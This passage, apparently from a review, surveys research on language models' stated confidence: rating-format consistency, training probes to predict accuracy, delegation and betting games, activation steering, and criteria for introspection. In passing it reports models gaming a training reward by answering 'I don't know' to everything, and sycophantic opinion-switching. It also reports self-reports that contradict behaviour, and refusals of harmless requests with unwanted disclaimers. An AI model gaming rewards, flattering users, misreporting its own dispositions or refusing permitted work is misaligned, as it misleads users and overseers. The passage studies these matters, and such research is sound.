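Larger models give more consistent ratings. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had models rate their confidence, effort, understanding, ability, and three more emotional qualities such as pleasantness. To check whether the ratings were noise, they gave four models five tasks with a scale from 1 to 10 and again with ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely". They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if the two formats give identical ratings and near 0 if the ratings are unrelated. The ICC for confidence ranged from 0.78 in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.95 in OpenAI's GPT 5.2 mini. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 across all the ratings related to competence, and from 0.55 to 0.83 for the emotional ones. Asking for one rating at a time instead of all seven together made even less difference, with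 an ICC for confidence of 0.90 or above.

Such agreement would be unlikely if the models were writing numbers at random. It does not show that the ratings are accurate, because a bias that appears in both formats would also produce agreement. Both scales also had ten ordered steps, so a model could do the second task by translating "to a large extent" into 7.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used less similar formats and found little agreement between them. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. The models expressed confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass, with points deducted for wrong answers. The researchers decided in advance that a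 rank correlation of 0.60 between formats would be adequate. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and choices, and 0.247 between labels and choices.

Several differences could explain the conflict. The Qwen models were smaller, and one of them had not been tuned for chat. They also gave ratings of 90 or higher in 87% of their numerical responses, which left little variation to correlate with the other formats. The choice to answer or pass is a decision, so its low correlations may reflect a gap between what models report and what they do, as well as an effect of format. That gap can't explain the low correlation between numbers and labels, since both are reports.

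People's ratings also change with the format. Dai and Wang, reviewing the psychological literature, note that the number of categories affects how reliable people's ratings are and that the end points of a scale pull their judgments toward particular values. Sensitivity to format therefore does not prove that a respondent lacks self-knowledge.

### How much variation is acceptable

Confidence ratings that never change will always agree across wordings. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models and included this case in a simulation. A respondent that always reports 50% gets a perfect score for stability, and a calibration error of zero if half its answers are right. Real ratings came close to this on one set of science questions, where stated confidence scored 1.00 for stability across different phrasings of the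 same answer but only 0.03 for sensitivity to answers with different meanings.

Variation between wordings must therefore be compared with variation between questions. A researcher can do this by having a model rate the same answers under several wordings and splitting the variance of the ratings into three parts. The first, *v*(question), comes from differences between questions that persist across wordings. The second, *v*(wording), comes from wordings that raise or lower every rating equally. The third, *v*(rest), comes from wordings that affect some questions more than others, together with random error. The form of ICC that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used estimates

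$$\text{ICC}=\frac{v_{\text{question}}}{v_{\text{question}}+v_{\text{wording}}+v_{\text{rest}}}$$

When Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction for answering in ten ways, stated confidence varied by a standard deviation of only one or two points on two sets of factual questions. Rewording the request for confidence itself could have a larger effect. Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 9 points between wordings of that request and 20 points between questions. The ICC is then 400 / (400 + 81) = 0.83. If the ratings are clustered, with a standard deviation of only 5 points between questions, the same sensitivity to wording accounts for most of the variance, and the ICC falls to 25 / (25 + 81) = 0.24. Averaging over seven wordings would raise this to about 0.68, but a user who asks once would still get the less reliable rating.

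The right threshold depends on the claim. To say that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, a researcher needs *v*(rest) to be small, because it changes the order of the ratings. A shift that affects every rating equally does not change AUROC, but it is the main threat to a claim that a model is overconfident. If one reasonable wording raises every rating by nine points, it can account for the average overconfidence of nine points that Michael and colleagues found over all their question sets. It could not fully account for an overconfidence of 40 points.

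Comparisons between people and models should also check whether the difference in confidence depends on the response format. Suppose people average 70% confidence with percentages and 74% with phrases, while a model averages 85% and 76%. The model is 15 points more confident than people with percentages but only 2 points more confident with phrases, so the claim that models are more confident than people would depend mostly on the use of percentages. Only an experiment that gives both groups both formats can detect this, and such an experiment directly tests measurement invariance.

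A study should use at least five wordings that all ask for the same judgment, chosen before the results are known. Changing whether the question comes before or after the answer, or whether it concerns the model's answer or someone else's, changes the judgment and should be tested in a separate comparison. The study should then report the result for each wording, the three variance components, and the agreement between at least two different formats, such as numbers and phrases. Kim and Kang add that it should print the full prompt and the exact text of any supplied answer, and report AUROC alongside calibration error. They also say it should call one measure of confidence better only if the uncertainty interval for the difference excludes zero in each context compared.

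## Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can make a model's confidence ratings more informative, but researchers still need to know what the model has learned. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other questions, it tracked how consistently each model gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was right.

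### How the two signals were separated

The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with 4 and 10 options, making five datasets in total. Because the models answered without written reasoning, Yax and colleagues could read the probability of each option instead of sampling answers.

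Write *pᵢ* for the probability of option *i* and *M* for the number of options. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

Consistency is 0 if the model picks every option equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer has high consistency but low accuracy.

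Yax and colleagues measured confidence before the answer. The untrained models wrote a percentage. For the trained models, the researchers added a small set of adjustable weights and a linear probe, which converts a model's internal activity into a number between 0 and 1. They trained both to match the original model's accuracy on each question. The adapted copy of the model writes nothing and can no longer answer questions, so its output is not stated confidence.

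The researchers drew the test questions from topics they had left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. In arithmetic, they left out multiplication by one-digit numbers but trained on multiplication by longer ones, so the arithmetic test was much closer to its training data than the other tests were to theirs.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

The average correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written number, because that switch happened at the same time as the training.

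Yax and colleagues tested whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency more closely by subtracting its correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means that confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy.

| Training data | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Left-out arithmetic, same dataset | +0.27 |
| Academic or medical | Left-out topics, same dataset | −0.12 |
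| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

For example, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence on medical questions correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its predictions were good for questions it usually got right, but far too high for many questions where it nearly always chose the same wrong option. On four-option arithmetic questions, its confidence correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

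Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. It later followed accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical training questions, but never did so on the left-out topics.

The probe might have tracked consistency only because it read the network's final activity, from which the model computes its answer. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained the models with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on academic and medical topics (a difference of −0.13). On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely, the difference almost vanished (+0.02). With the original probe, confidence had also shifted from following accuracy toward following consistency as questions became less similar to the training data, with a correlation of 0.49. That correlation fell to 0.07 with the middle probe, which suggests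 that the arithmetic questions were responsible for much of the original correlation.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model succeed and fail on similar questions. But the correlation of 0.99 on individual arithmetic questions is very high for knowledge of a track record. Training may instead have taught the adapted copy to work out the products and check the original model's answers against them, rather than to estimate how reliable those answers are. A researcher could test this by training a second probe to pick the correct option from the same internal activity.

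### A question answered wrongly 95 times in 100

Suppose a model answers a four-option question 100 times, choosing the same wrong option 95 times and the right one 5 times. Its accuracy is 0.05 and its consistency is 0.86. If it had chosen the right option 95 times and one wrong option 5 times, its accuracy would be 0.95 but its consistency would still be 0.86, so a rating based on consistency would be the same in both cases.

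Such a rating can nevertheless be the best available prediction. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that option *i* is correct, judging by how often the model's answers have been right on questions with a similar spread of answers. The expected accuracy is

$$E[\text{accuracy}]=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,q_i$$

If the model's first choice is right on 90% of such questions and its second choice on the other 10%, the sum is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A model trained to minimize squared error should predict 0.86 for this question, even though it answers correctly only 5 times in 100. If the option probabilities are well calibrated, *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ* and the sum becomes Σ*pᵢ*², which is never lower than 1/*M*. That would explain why Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the four-option medical questions, although its true accuracy was often lower.

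Good calibration on one set of questions doesn't show that a model can detect its errors in general. For example, a model might take two quizzes of 200 questions each, one covering ordinary school knowledge and the other containing many common misconceptions. On 100 questions in each quiz, it gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5%, and one of these two is always correct. On the other 100, it picks all four options equally often.

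| | School knowledge | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent questions with the right favorite | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Confidence on consistent questions | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy on consistent questions | 86% | 41% |
| Confidence and accuracy on the rest | 25% | 25% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.59 |

On the first quiz, the model looks well calibrated and fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it gives the same rating to the ten questions it consistently gets wrong as to the 90 it consistently gets right. The second quiz has more questions like those ten, so the model scores badly on both measures even though the way it rates itself hasn't changed.

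### Training on "Do you know the answer?"

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used a different training signal. The model answered a trivia question in one chat, and in a separate chat it replied yes or no to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on both replies, and moved the model toward the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matched whether the answer was correct. When the researchers had rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything, which made its "no" replies correct.

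The main measure applies the *d′* formula from signal detection theory to the yes and no replies. *H* becomes the share of correctly answered questions to which the model said yes, and *F* the share of wrongly answered ones. The researchers also tested a method that trains a model only for calibration. The results for Qwen2.5 3B show how far calibration and discrimination can diverge:

| Training | ECE | *d′* of yes/no replies | AUROC | Accuracy |
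|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 35.7% |
| Calibration only | 0.021 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 37.0% |
| Paired questions | not reported | 1.02 | 0.75 | 51.2% |

Calibration training removed nearly all the calibration error but barely improved the model's ability to separate what it knew from what it didn't. Paired-question training improved that ability much more. It also raised accuracy by more than 15 points in this model, so it changed the answers as well as the model's stated confidence in them.

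A model could do well on the yes/no question by recognizing familiar topics. To rule this out, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on facts about invented events, then gave it the paired training on ordinary trivia. Its *d′* on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they interpret as evidence that it drew on its internal states.

The published percentages cast doubt on that conclusion. After training, the model got 48.91% of the questions about invented events wrong, and its yes/no replies about whether it knew the answer matched its correctness on 48.97%. Saying no to every question would have matched on 48.91%. Together with a *d′* of 0.65, these figures imply that the model said yes to fewer than one question in a thousand. The apparent improvement would then depend on a few replies, while on about half the questions the model said it didn't know an answer that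 it could give correctly.

### A preregistered failure and a partial rescue

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state more informative confidence percentages. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this target "self-consistency", but it measures accuracy over repeated samples. If the model gives the same wrong name all ten times, its answers are perfectly consistent, but the target is 5%.

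The preregistered plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, so the model trained mostly on examples of high confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on new questions, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules Cacioli had set in advance, the project should have stopped there.

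After seeing this failure, Cacioli changed the training to use all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. It stayed at 0.501 when Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, so learning to write a wider range of numbers was not enough to produce the gain. The model had learned something about which questions it would get right, although it may have relied on features of the questions that an outside observer could also use.

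Almost all the model's ratings on the 1,000 test questions were now 5% or 95%. Answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Average confidence was about 50%, almost equal to the accuracy of 49.7%, but only because the 95% ratings were about 18 points too high and the 5% ratings were about 17 points too low.

The gain carried over only weakly to MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. This resembles the local accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues found, but it comes from one model and one training run. It is also unclear whether the ratings follow accuracy or consistency, because the study doesn't report how often the model's wrong answers agreed. Ten wrong answers to a question received the same target whether they were identical or all different.

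### Where the stated number comes from

Studies of models' internal activity can test whether a rating depends on a separate evaluation of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues, who found the confidence signal at the line break after an answer, also examined whether the model assesses its answer only when asked for a rating, or does so while finishing the answer and retrieves the result later.

Their experiments on Gemma 3 27B favor retrieval. Adding a "high confidence" pattern to the activity at the line break raised the rating most in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the same intervention worked best in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the information moves from the line break to that token. When the researchers blocked the last token from reading the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. Blocking it from reading the line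 break changed about 21%, but only with a short prompt, perhaps because longer prompts gave the information other routes.

Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the first word of the answer did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question separately from producing it. This is evidence of the second-order evaluation that Steyvers and Peters thought models might not form unless prompted. In the main experiment, though, stated confidence predicted whether answers were correct slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

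In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied what makes two models with 3 billion parameters rate their confidence too high. When a model answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer with the correct one. Where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, they traced the difference to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

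Those components did not respond to whether the answer was true. In a control experiment on Qwen2.5 3B, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with four kinds of text. For example, when the model had called a politician an architect, the replacements were "politician", "political leader", "priest" and "board game". The table gives the average change in the model's preference for high numbers.

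| Replacement | Average change |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | −8.68 |

The preference fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true. This conclusion is limited because they selected cases in which replacing the answer had sharply lowered confidence. In other cases, substituting the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. The models therefore seem to strongly prefer their own answers but also respond somewhat to correctness.

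Weakening the components improved calibration, but part of the improvement came from lower confidence ratings rather than better judgments. On one set of questions, a moderate intervention reduced the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063. A slightly stronger one reduced it further, to 0.020, but increased the average squared difference between confidence and correctness from 0.146 to 0.161. When calibration improves but squared error increases, the ratings usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

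### Consistency as a basis for human confidence

Models that rely on consistency would share this trait with people. Asher Koriat, whose theory of cues Cash and colleagues used to explain postdictions, also proposed that confidence rests on self-consistency. On this account, a person making a choice recalls several considerations, picks the answer that most of them favor, and feels more confident the more they agree.

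Suppose someone draws seven considerations about a misleading question, each with an 80% chance of favoring the wrong answer, and chooses the answer that most of them favor. She will be wrong about 97% of the time. On average, 81% of her considerations support her answer when it is wrong, compared with 59% when it is right. Her confidence would therefore be higher when she is wrong, even though she has correctly assessed how much her considerations agree. People and models can both make this mistake when their information consistently favors the wrong answer.

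Yax and colleagues cite some direct evidence for this in people, a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian in which confidence in perceptual judgments followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. Yax and colleagues argue that neither people nor models have access to the truth, so agreement with their own beliefs may be the best available guide.

The parallel is better evidence that people and models show a similar pattern than that they share a mechanism. Caziot and Mamassian measured the chance that a person would give the same answer again, whereas Yax and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's probabilities were at one moment. A concentrated distribution doesn't show that the model compared several considerations. The models also learned to follow consistency through training, and the result was read with a probe. The experiment therefore doesn't show that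 the percentages in ordinary overconfidence tests depend on consistency, and before training those percentages had almost no relation to accuracy.

A direct comparison would give the same questions twice to people and to models that haven't been trained to predict their own accuracy, with enough time between sessions for people to forget their first answers. Many of the questions would be ones that both groups tend to get wrong in the same way. If stated confidence predicts whether an answer will be repeated in both groups, even among wrong answers alone, the case that their confidence has a shared basis would be much stronger.

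## Whether stated confidence predicts what a model does

Someone who says she is 90% sure of one answer and 55% sure of another should be more willing to bet on the first. If she isn't, her ratings may have little to do with how she makes decisions. A model's behavior provides separate evidence because the model can pass, ask for help, take a bet or change an answer without writing a number. Two ratings can agree because they use the same scale or because the model tends to write 95, but that tendency can't explain why the model passes on one question and answers another.

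It is possible to calculate how action should follow confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *λ* points and passing earns nothing. A respondent with probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, she should answer if she is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 4, she needs to be 80% sure, and with a penalty of 100, about 99%.

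### Tests built for animals

Psychologists have built tests that measure an animal's confidence without requiring a report. In an opt-out test, the animal does a perception or memory task of varying difficulty and may decline a trial. In a wagering test, it stakes something on a choice it has already made. The rats' waiting times mentioned earlier come from wagering tests. In the version Kumaran describes, a rodent goes left or right depending on which odor in a mixture is stronger, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Waiting delays the next trial, so it is worthwhile only if the choice was probably right.

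The main objection is that an animal could pass by learning a response to difficult stimuli. Suppose a monkey earns food for correctly pressing "high" or "low" after a tone, and a smaller but certain reward for pressing a third button. The monkey makes many errors on tones in the middle of the range. With practice, it can learn to press the third button for these tones, just as it learned to press "high" for high ones. It would then decline the difficult trials and do better on the rest without monitoring anything about itself. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by using new stimuli, withholding feedback, or requiring the decision before the test stimulus appears.

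A language model could likewise pass on any question that looks obscure. In Cacioli's screening study, models had to keep or withdraw their answers and bet on them. Cacioli accepts a related objection, that such choices are trained policies and not introspective reports, and claims only that they can carry information about which answers are right. This is weaker than the metacognition claim.

### Delegating a question and answering again

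Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal tests into two games. In the Delegate Game, a model sees 50 questions with its own answers and learns which questions a teammate got right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. The questions were graduate-level science problems and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

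A model that can predict which questions it is likely to get right can gain a lot in this game. Suppose it gets 80% right on half the questions and 20% on the other half, and its teammate gets 50% right throughout. Either alone would score 50%. If the model answers the first half and delegates the second, the team scores 65%.

To address the learned-response objection, Ackerman measured how well a model's earlier success on a question predicted its decision to answer, after removing the influence of visible signs of difficulty. These included the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, their own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With *x* for earlier success, *y* for the decision to answer and *z* for how easy the question looks, the partial correlation is

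$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose success and the decision each correlate 0.5 with how easy the question looks. If the model decides only by how easy the question looks, success and the decision will correlate 0.25, and their partial correlation, controlling for how easy the question looks, will be 0. If success and the decision correlate 0.4 instead, the partial correlation will be 0.2. This control works only as well as the researcher's measure of what makes a question look easy.

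Many models had partial correlations above zero, but the highest across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Newer models generally did better. When Ackerman replaced earlier success with how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options, the highest value rose to nearly 0.5. The decisions thus followed the models' uncertainty more closely than their accuracy.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. Models often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on those. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a poor result in this game can come from a bias toward answering.

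Ackerman also had models rate their confidence directly. Compared with the models' game decisions, these ratings depended more on visible signs of difficulty and, in most cases, were less closely related to the models' uncertainty. Stated confidence may therefore be a worse measure of the information a model can use than its choices are.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is shown a question it has answered before, told that its answer was wrong, and asked for a different one, but the prompt hides the original answer. In a control version, the prompt says that the response was lost and asks the model to choose again. A model that changes 30% of its answers in the control and 65% in the game has achieved half of the possible increase, (65 − 30) / (100 − 30). The best models reached about that level. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results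 on both multiple-choice sets that could not be explained by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. The game does not test whether a model can judge how likely its answer is to be right, and the models that did best in one game were often not the best in the other.

### Choices under a penalty

Varying the penalty for a wrong answer tests whether a model acts on its stated confidence when the stakes change. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied this penalty from 0 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the models declined to answer about equally often whatever the penalty. At high penalties, they lost far more points than they would have by using their stated confidence to decide when to answer, so their ratings contained useful information that they did not act on.

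Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models whether to take on tasks where failure carried a penalty. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the choices turned out badly. After failures within the conversation, some models lowered their estimates and made better choices, while others did not.

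These results disagree about whether confidence guides choice, possibly because the tasks differ. Developers train and rank models on exams that give no credit for skipping a question, so a model may keep answering exam questions because of its training, even if it can estimate its chance of being right. Failing a test that penalizes wrong answers therefore doesn't show that a model can't estimate this chance.

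### Changing confidence and watching the choice

A correlation between confidence and choice can arise because both depend on the question. The strongest test is to change the confidence while keeping the question the same. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using factual questions with four answer options.

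Models first answered 1,000 questions with no way to pass, then saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. Its token probability from the first round, adjusted for calibration, predicted which questions it declined far better than their general difficulty did. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it still answered.

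For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They calculated the difference between its activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to declining and its activity on 25 where that preference was weak. They then added this difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions or subtracted it from that activity. The model declined 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting for low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting for high confidence.

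This effect is large, but its interpretation is less certain. The researchers defined "confidence" for this step as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. An intervention that raises this margin should reduce declining almost by definition, whether or not it changes how sure the model is. Their follow-up analysis has the same problem. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering, but Gemma declines exactly when declining is the most probable option, so the supposed cause is nearly the same thing as the choice.

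Ackerman tested a related concern in the Delegate Game. If "delegate" shares probability with the answer letters, a strong preference for B automatically makes delegating less likely, even if the model hasn't assessed B. When models had to decide whether to delegate before they could answer, the link between uncertainty and delegation weakened but generally remained.

The accuracy figures from Gemma also suggest that its choice to answer or decline depended only loosely on whether its answer would be right. Under low-confidence steering, it answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When it answered 93% of the questions, it got 53.7% right. If the smaller group lies within the larger one, the additional answers were about 51% accurate, only 8 or 9 points lower than the smaller group. The prompt may have contributed, because it included a warning that some questions might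 have no correct option. A model could then decline because the options looked wrong, not because it was unsure.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also collected stated confidence, which avoids the problem of competing options. In a separate prompt, each model received the question with its earlier answer and chose one of ten phrases from "no chance" to "almost certain". In all four models tested, these ratings predicted whether the model declined to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty. But the ratings were worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers.

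Kumaran tested whether stated confidence predicts a model's decision to answer, using eight models. Each model gave an answer and a confidence rating before any mention that it could decline to answer. It later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On average over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 in AUROC. Token probability showed no such difference.

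Stated confidence would predict a model's choices somewhat better than its correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model keeps every answer it rates above 70% and declines the rest, its ratings predict its choices perfectly, but luck and error still make them imperfect predictors of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain, in the four models that answered without extended reasoning. The remainder still predicted choices (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4, Kumaran also derived an intervention from activity related to stated confidence before the model had the option to decline. This intervention also changed later choices, which partly answers the objection to the earlier steering experiment.

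Stated confidence seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that is separate from evidence that the answer is right. Showing that a confidence rating predicts behavior therefore isn't enough to show that it measures self-knowledge. A respondent who rated long answers highly and later kept only those would show perfect agreement between rating and choice, even if length had nothing to do with correctness.

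### Questionnaires and behavior in 11 models

In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behavior, while a stated intention to do a specific thing correlates about 0.47 with doing it. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds for 11 language models. They compared a standard personality inventory with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which ask about attitudes and intentions toward one action.

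The models answered the questions and did the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behavior for the specific questions.

| Task | Behavior measured | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Confidence ratings on factual questions, and their revision | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Switching to another person's opinion on a moral dilemma | 0.47 | −0.07 |
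| Risk-taking | Number of cards turned over in a gambling game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Leaving out implicit bias, the average correlation between self-reports and behavior within one conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure. The personality inventory barely predicted behavior on the other three tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. When self-reports and tasks were in separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive correlation over all the tasks. The relationship for implicit bias remained but was reversed, since models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses.

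The match with people is looser than it looks, because the human figure describes differences between people, whereas each model's correlation comes from about 54 runs of that model under different settings and two versions of the questionnaire. The two versions described opposite policies, such as relying on one's own judgment or deferring when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whichever policy they had been asked to evaluate.

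Models' self-reports can differ from their behavior even when the questionnaire is specific. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire from behaviors particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Its scores were reliable, but a gap between self-report and behavior remained.

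A confidence rating such as "80% sure that absinthe is a liqueur", which concerns one particular answer, deserves more trust than a model's general statement that it is cautious or well calibrated. But the correlations don't transfer to confidence ratings, because in the honesty task those ratings were the behavior and the self-report was an attitude toward calibrated or stable confidence. Kocielnik and colleagues did not test whether a model's rating of one answer predicts whether it will bet on that answer.

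### Separating the report from the choice

If a model's bets match its stated confidence within one conversation, this may only show that the model stays consistent with its own text. If it has just written "60%", it can accept a bet that requires 50% by comparing two visible numbers. Earlier text had a large effect in the sycophancy results, where several models almost never gave in to the other person's opinion when their questionnaire answers were in the conversation, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time when those answers were absent. A model's attachment to earlier answers, described in the section on revised score estimates, could similarly affect its bets.

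This consistency helps a user who sees a rating and then gives the model a related decision in the same chat. But it can't show that the rating and the decision come from a shared state that existed before the model wrote the rating.

To test for such a state, a researcher should collect the report and the choice in separate conversations. In the first, the model answers a question and rates its confidence in the answer, with no mention of a later choice. In the second, the researcher gives the same model the question and its answer, without the rating, and offers a bet. The researcher includes the answer because the model might otherwise choose a different one. In Ackerman's game, models' answers differed from their earlier ones nearly 30% of the time. The researcher should also remove any written reasoning, since a phrase such as "I'm not certain" can reveal the model's earlier confidence.

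The researcher should also vary the odds. A model with a stable estimate of 70% should accept bets that break even at a 60% chance of being correct and refuse those that break even at 80%. In another condition, the researcher could show the model a false rating, such as 40% when it had originally given 80%. If the model's choice follows the displayed number, it is using the text. If the original rating still predicts the choice, the model has another source of information, though that might be the apparent difficulty of the question.

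*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used much of this design for beliefs about the world. Nine models judged, for example, whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. The models answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases per subject, giving probabilities, decisions or bets. The same threshold appeared in different forms. A bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 20%. A medical test is worth taking above the same probability of disease if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

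In the most capable models, one stated probability provided more than 90% of the predictive accuracy available from all the other responses together. This agreement between stated probabilities and decisions can't come from copying an earlier rating. Weaker models' probabilities predicted their decisions much less accurately, and these models often required a higher probability when the same decision was worded as a bet.

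Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case depended on which reasoning it had just written. These probabilities generally predicted the model's decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, but they still had some predictive power when the reasoning differed.

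These experiments make it plausible that strong models have fairly stable estimates that guide several kinds of choice. They don't show that the estimates are about the model's own knowledge, because these probabilities, like those in the life-expectancy task, depend on the case rather than the model.

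## Tests that require access to the model's own state

Evidence for the metacognition claim has to come from a task that an outsider can't do equally well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for such a task in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) and applied them to experiments in which language models had seemed to report their own internal states. They concluded that current evidence does not establish that models monitor themselves.

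### Two conditions for a test of introspection

The first condition is privileged access. A respondent must not be able to solve the task from cues in the input, such as the obscurity of a question's topic. The second condition is second-order computation. A model's first-order computation works on the task, for example by choosing the next word of an answer. A second-order computation represents something about that process, for example that it is unreliable this time. It isn't enough for one part of a network to read another part's output, since every layer of a language model does that.

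An accurate self-report is not enough to meet this condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a model in which tampering makes the values in one layer unusually large, and large values directly raise the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered." The report would be reliable, and nobody could produce it from the prompt alone. Yet the model could simply be detecting large values, without representing the tampering itself. To test this, a researcher would look for ordinary prompts that produce large values and ways of tampering that leave the values small. A sensor for large values would report tampering on the ordinary prompts and miss the real tampering, while a model that represents the tampering should report only the real tampering.

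### Predicting labels taken from hidden activity

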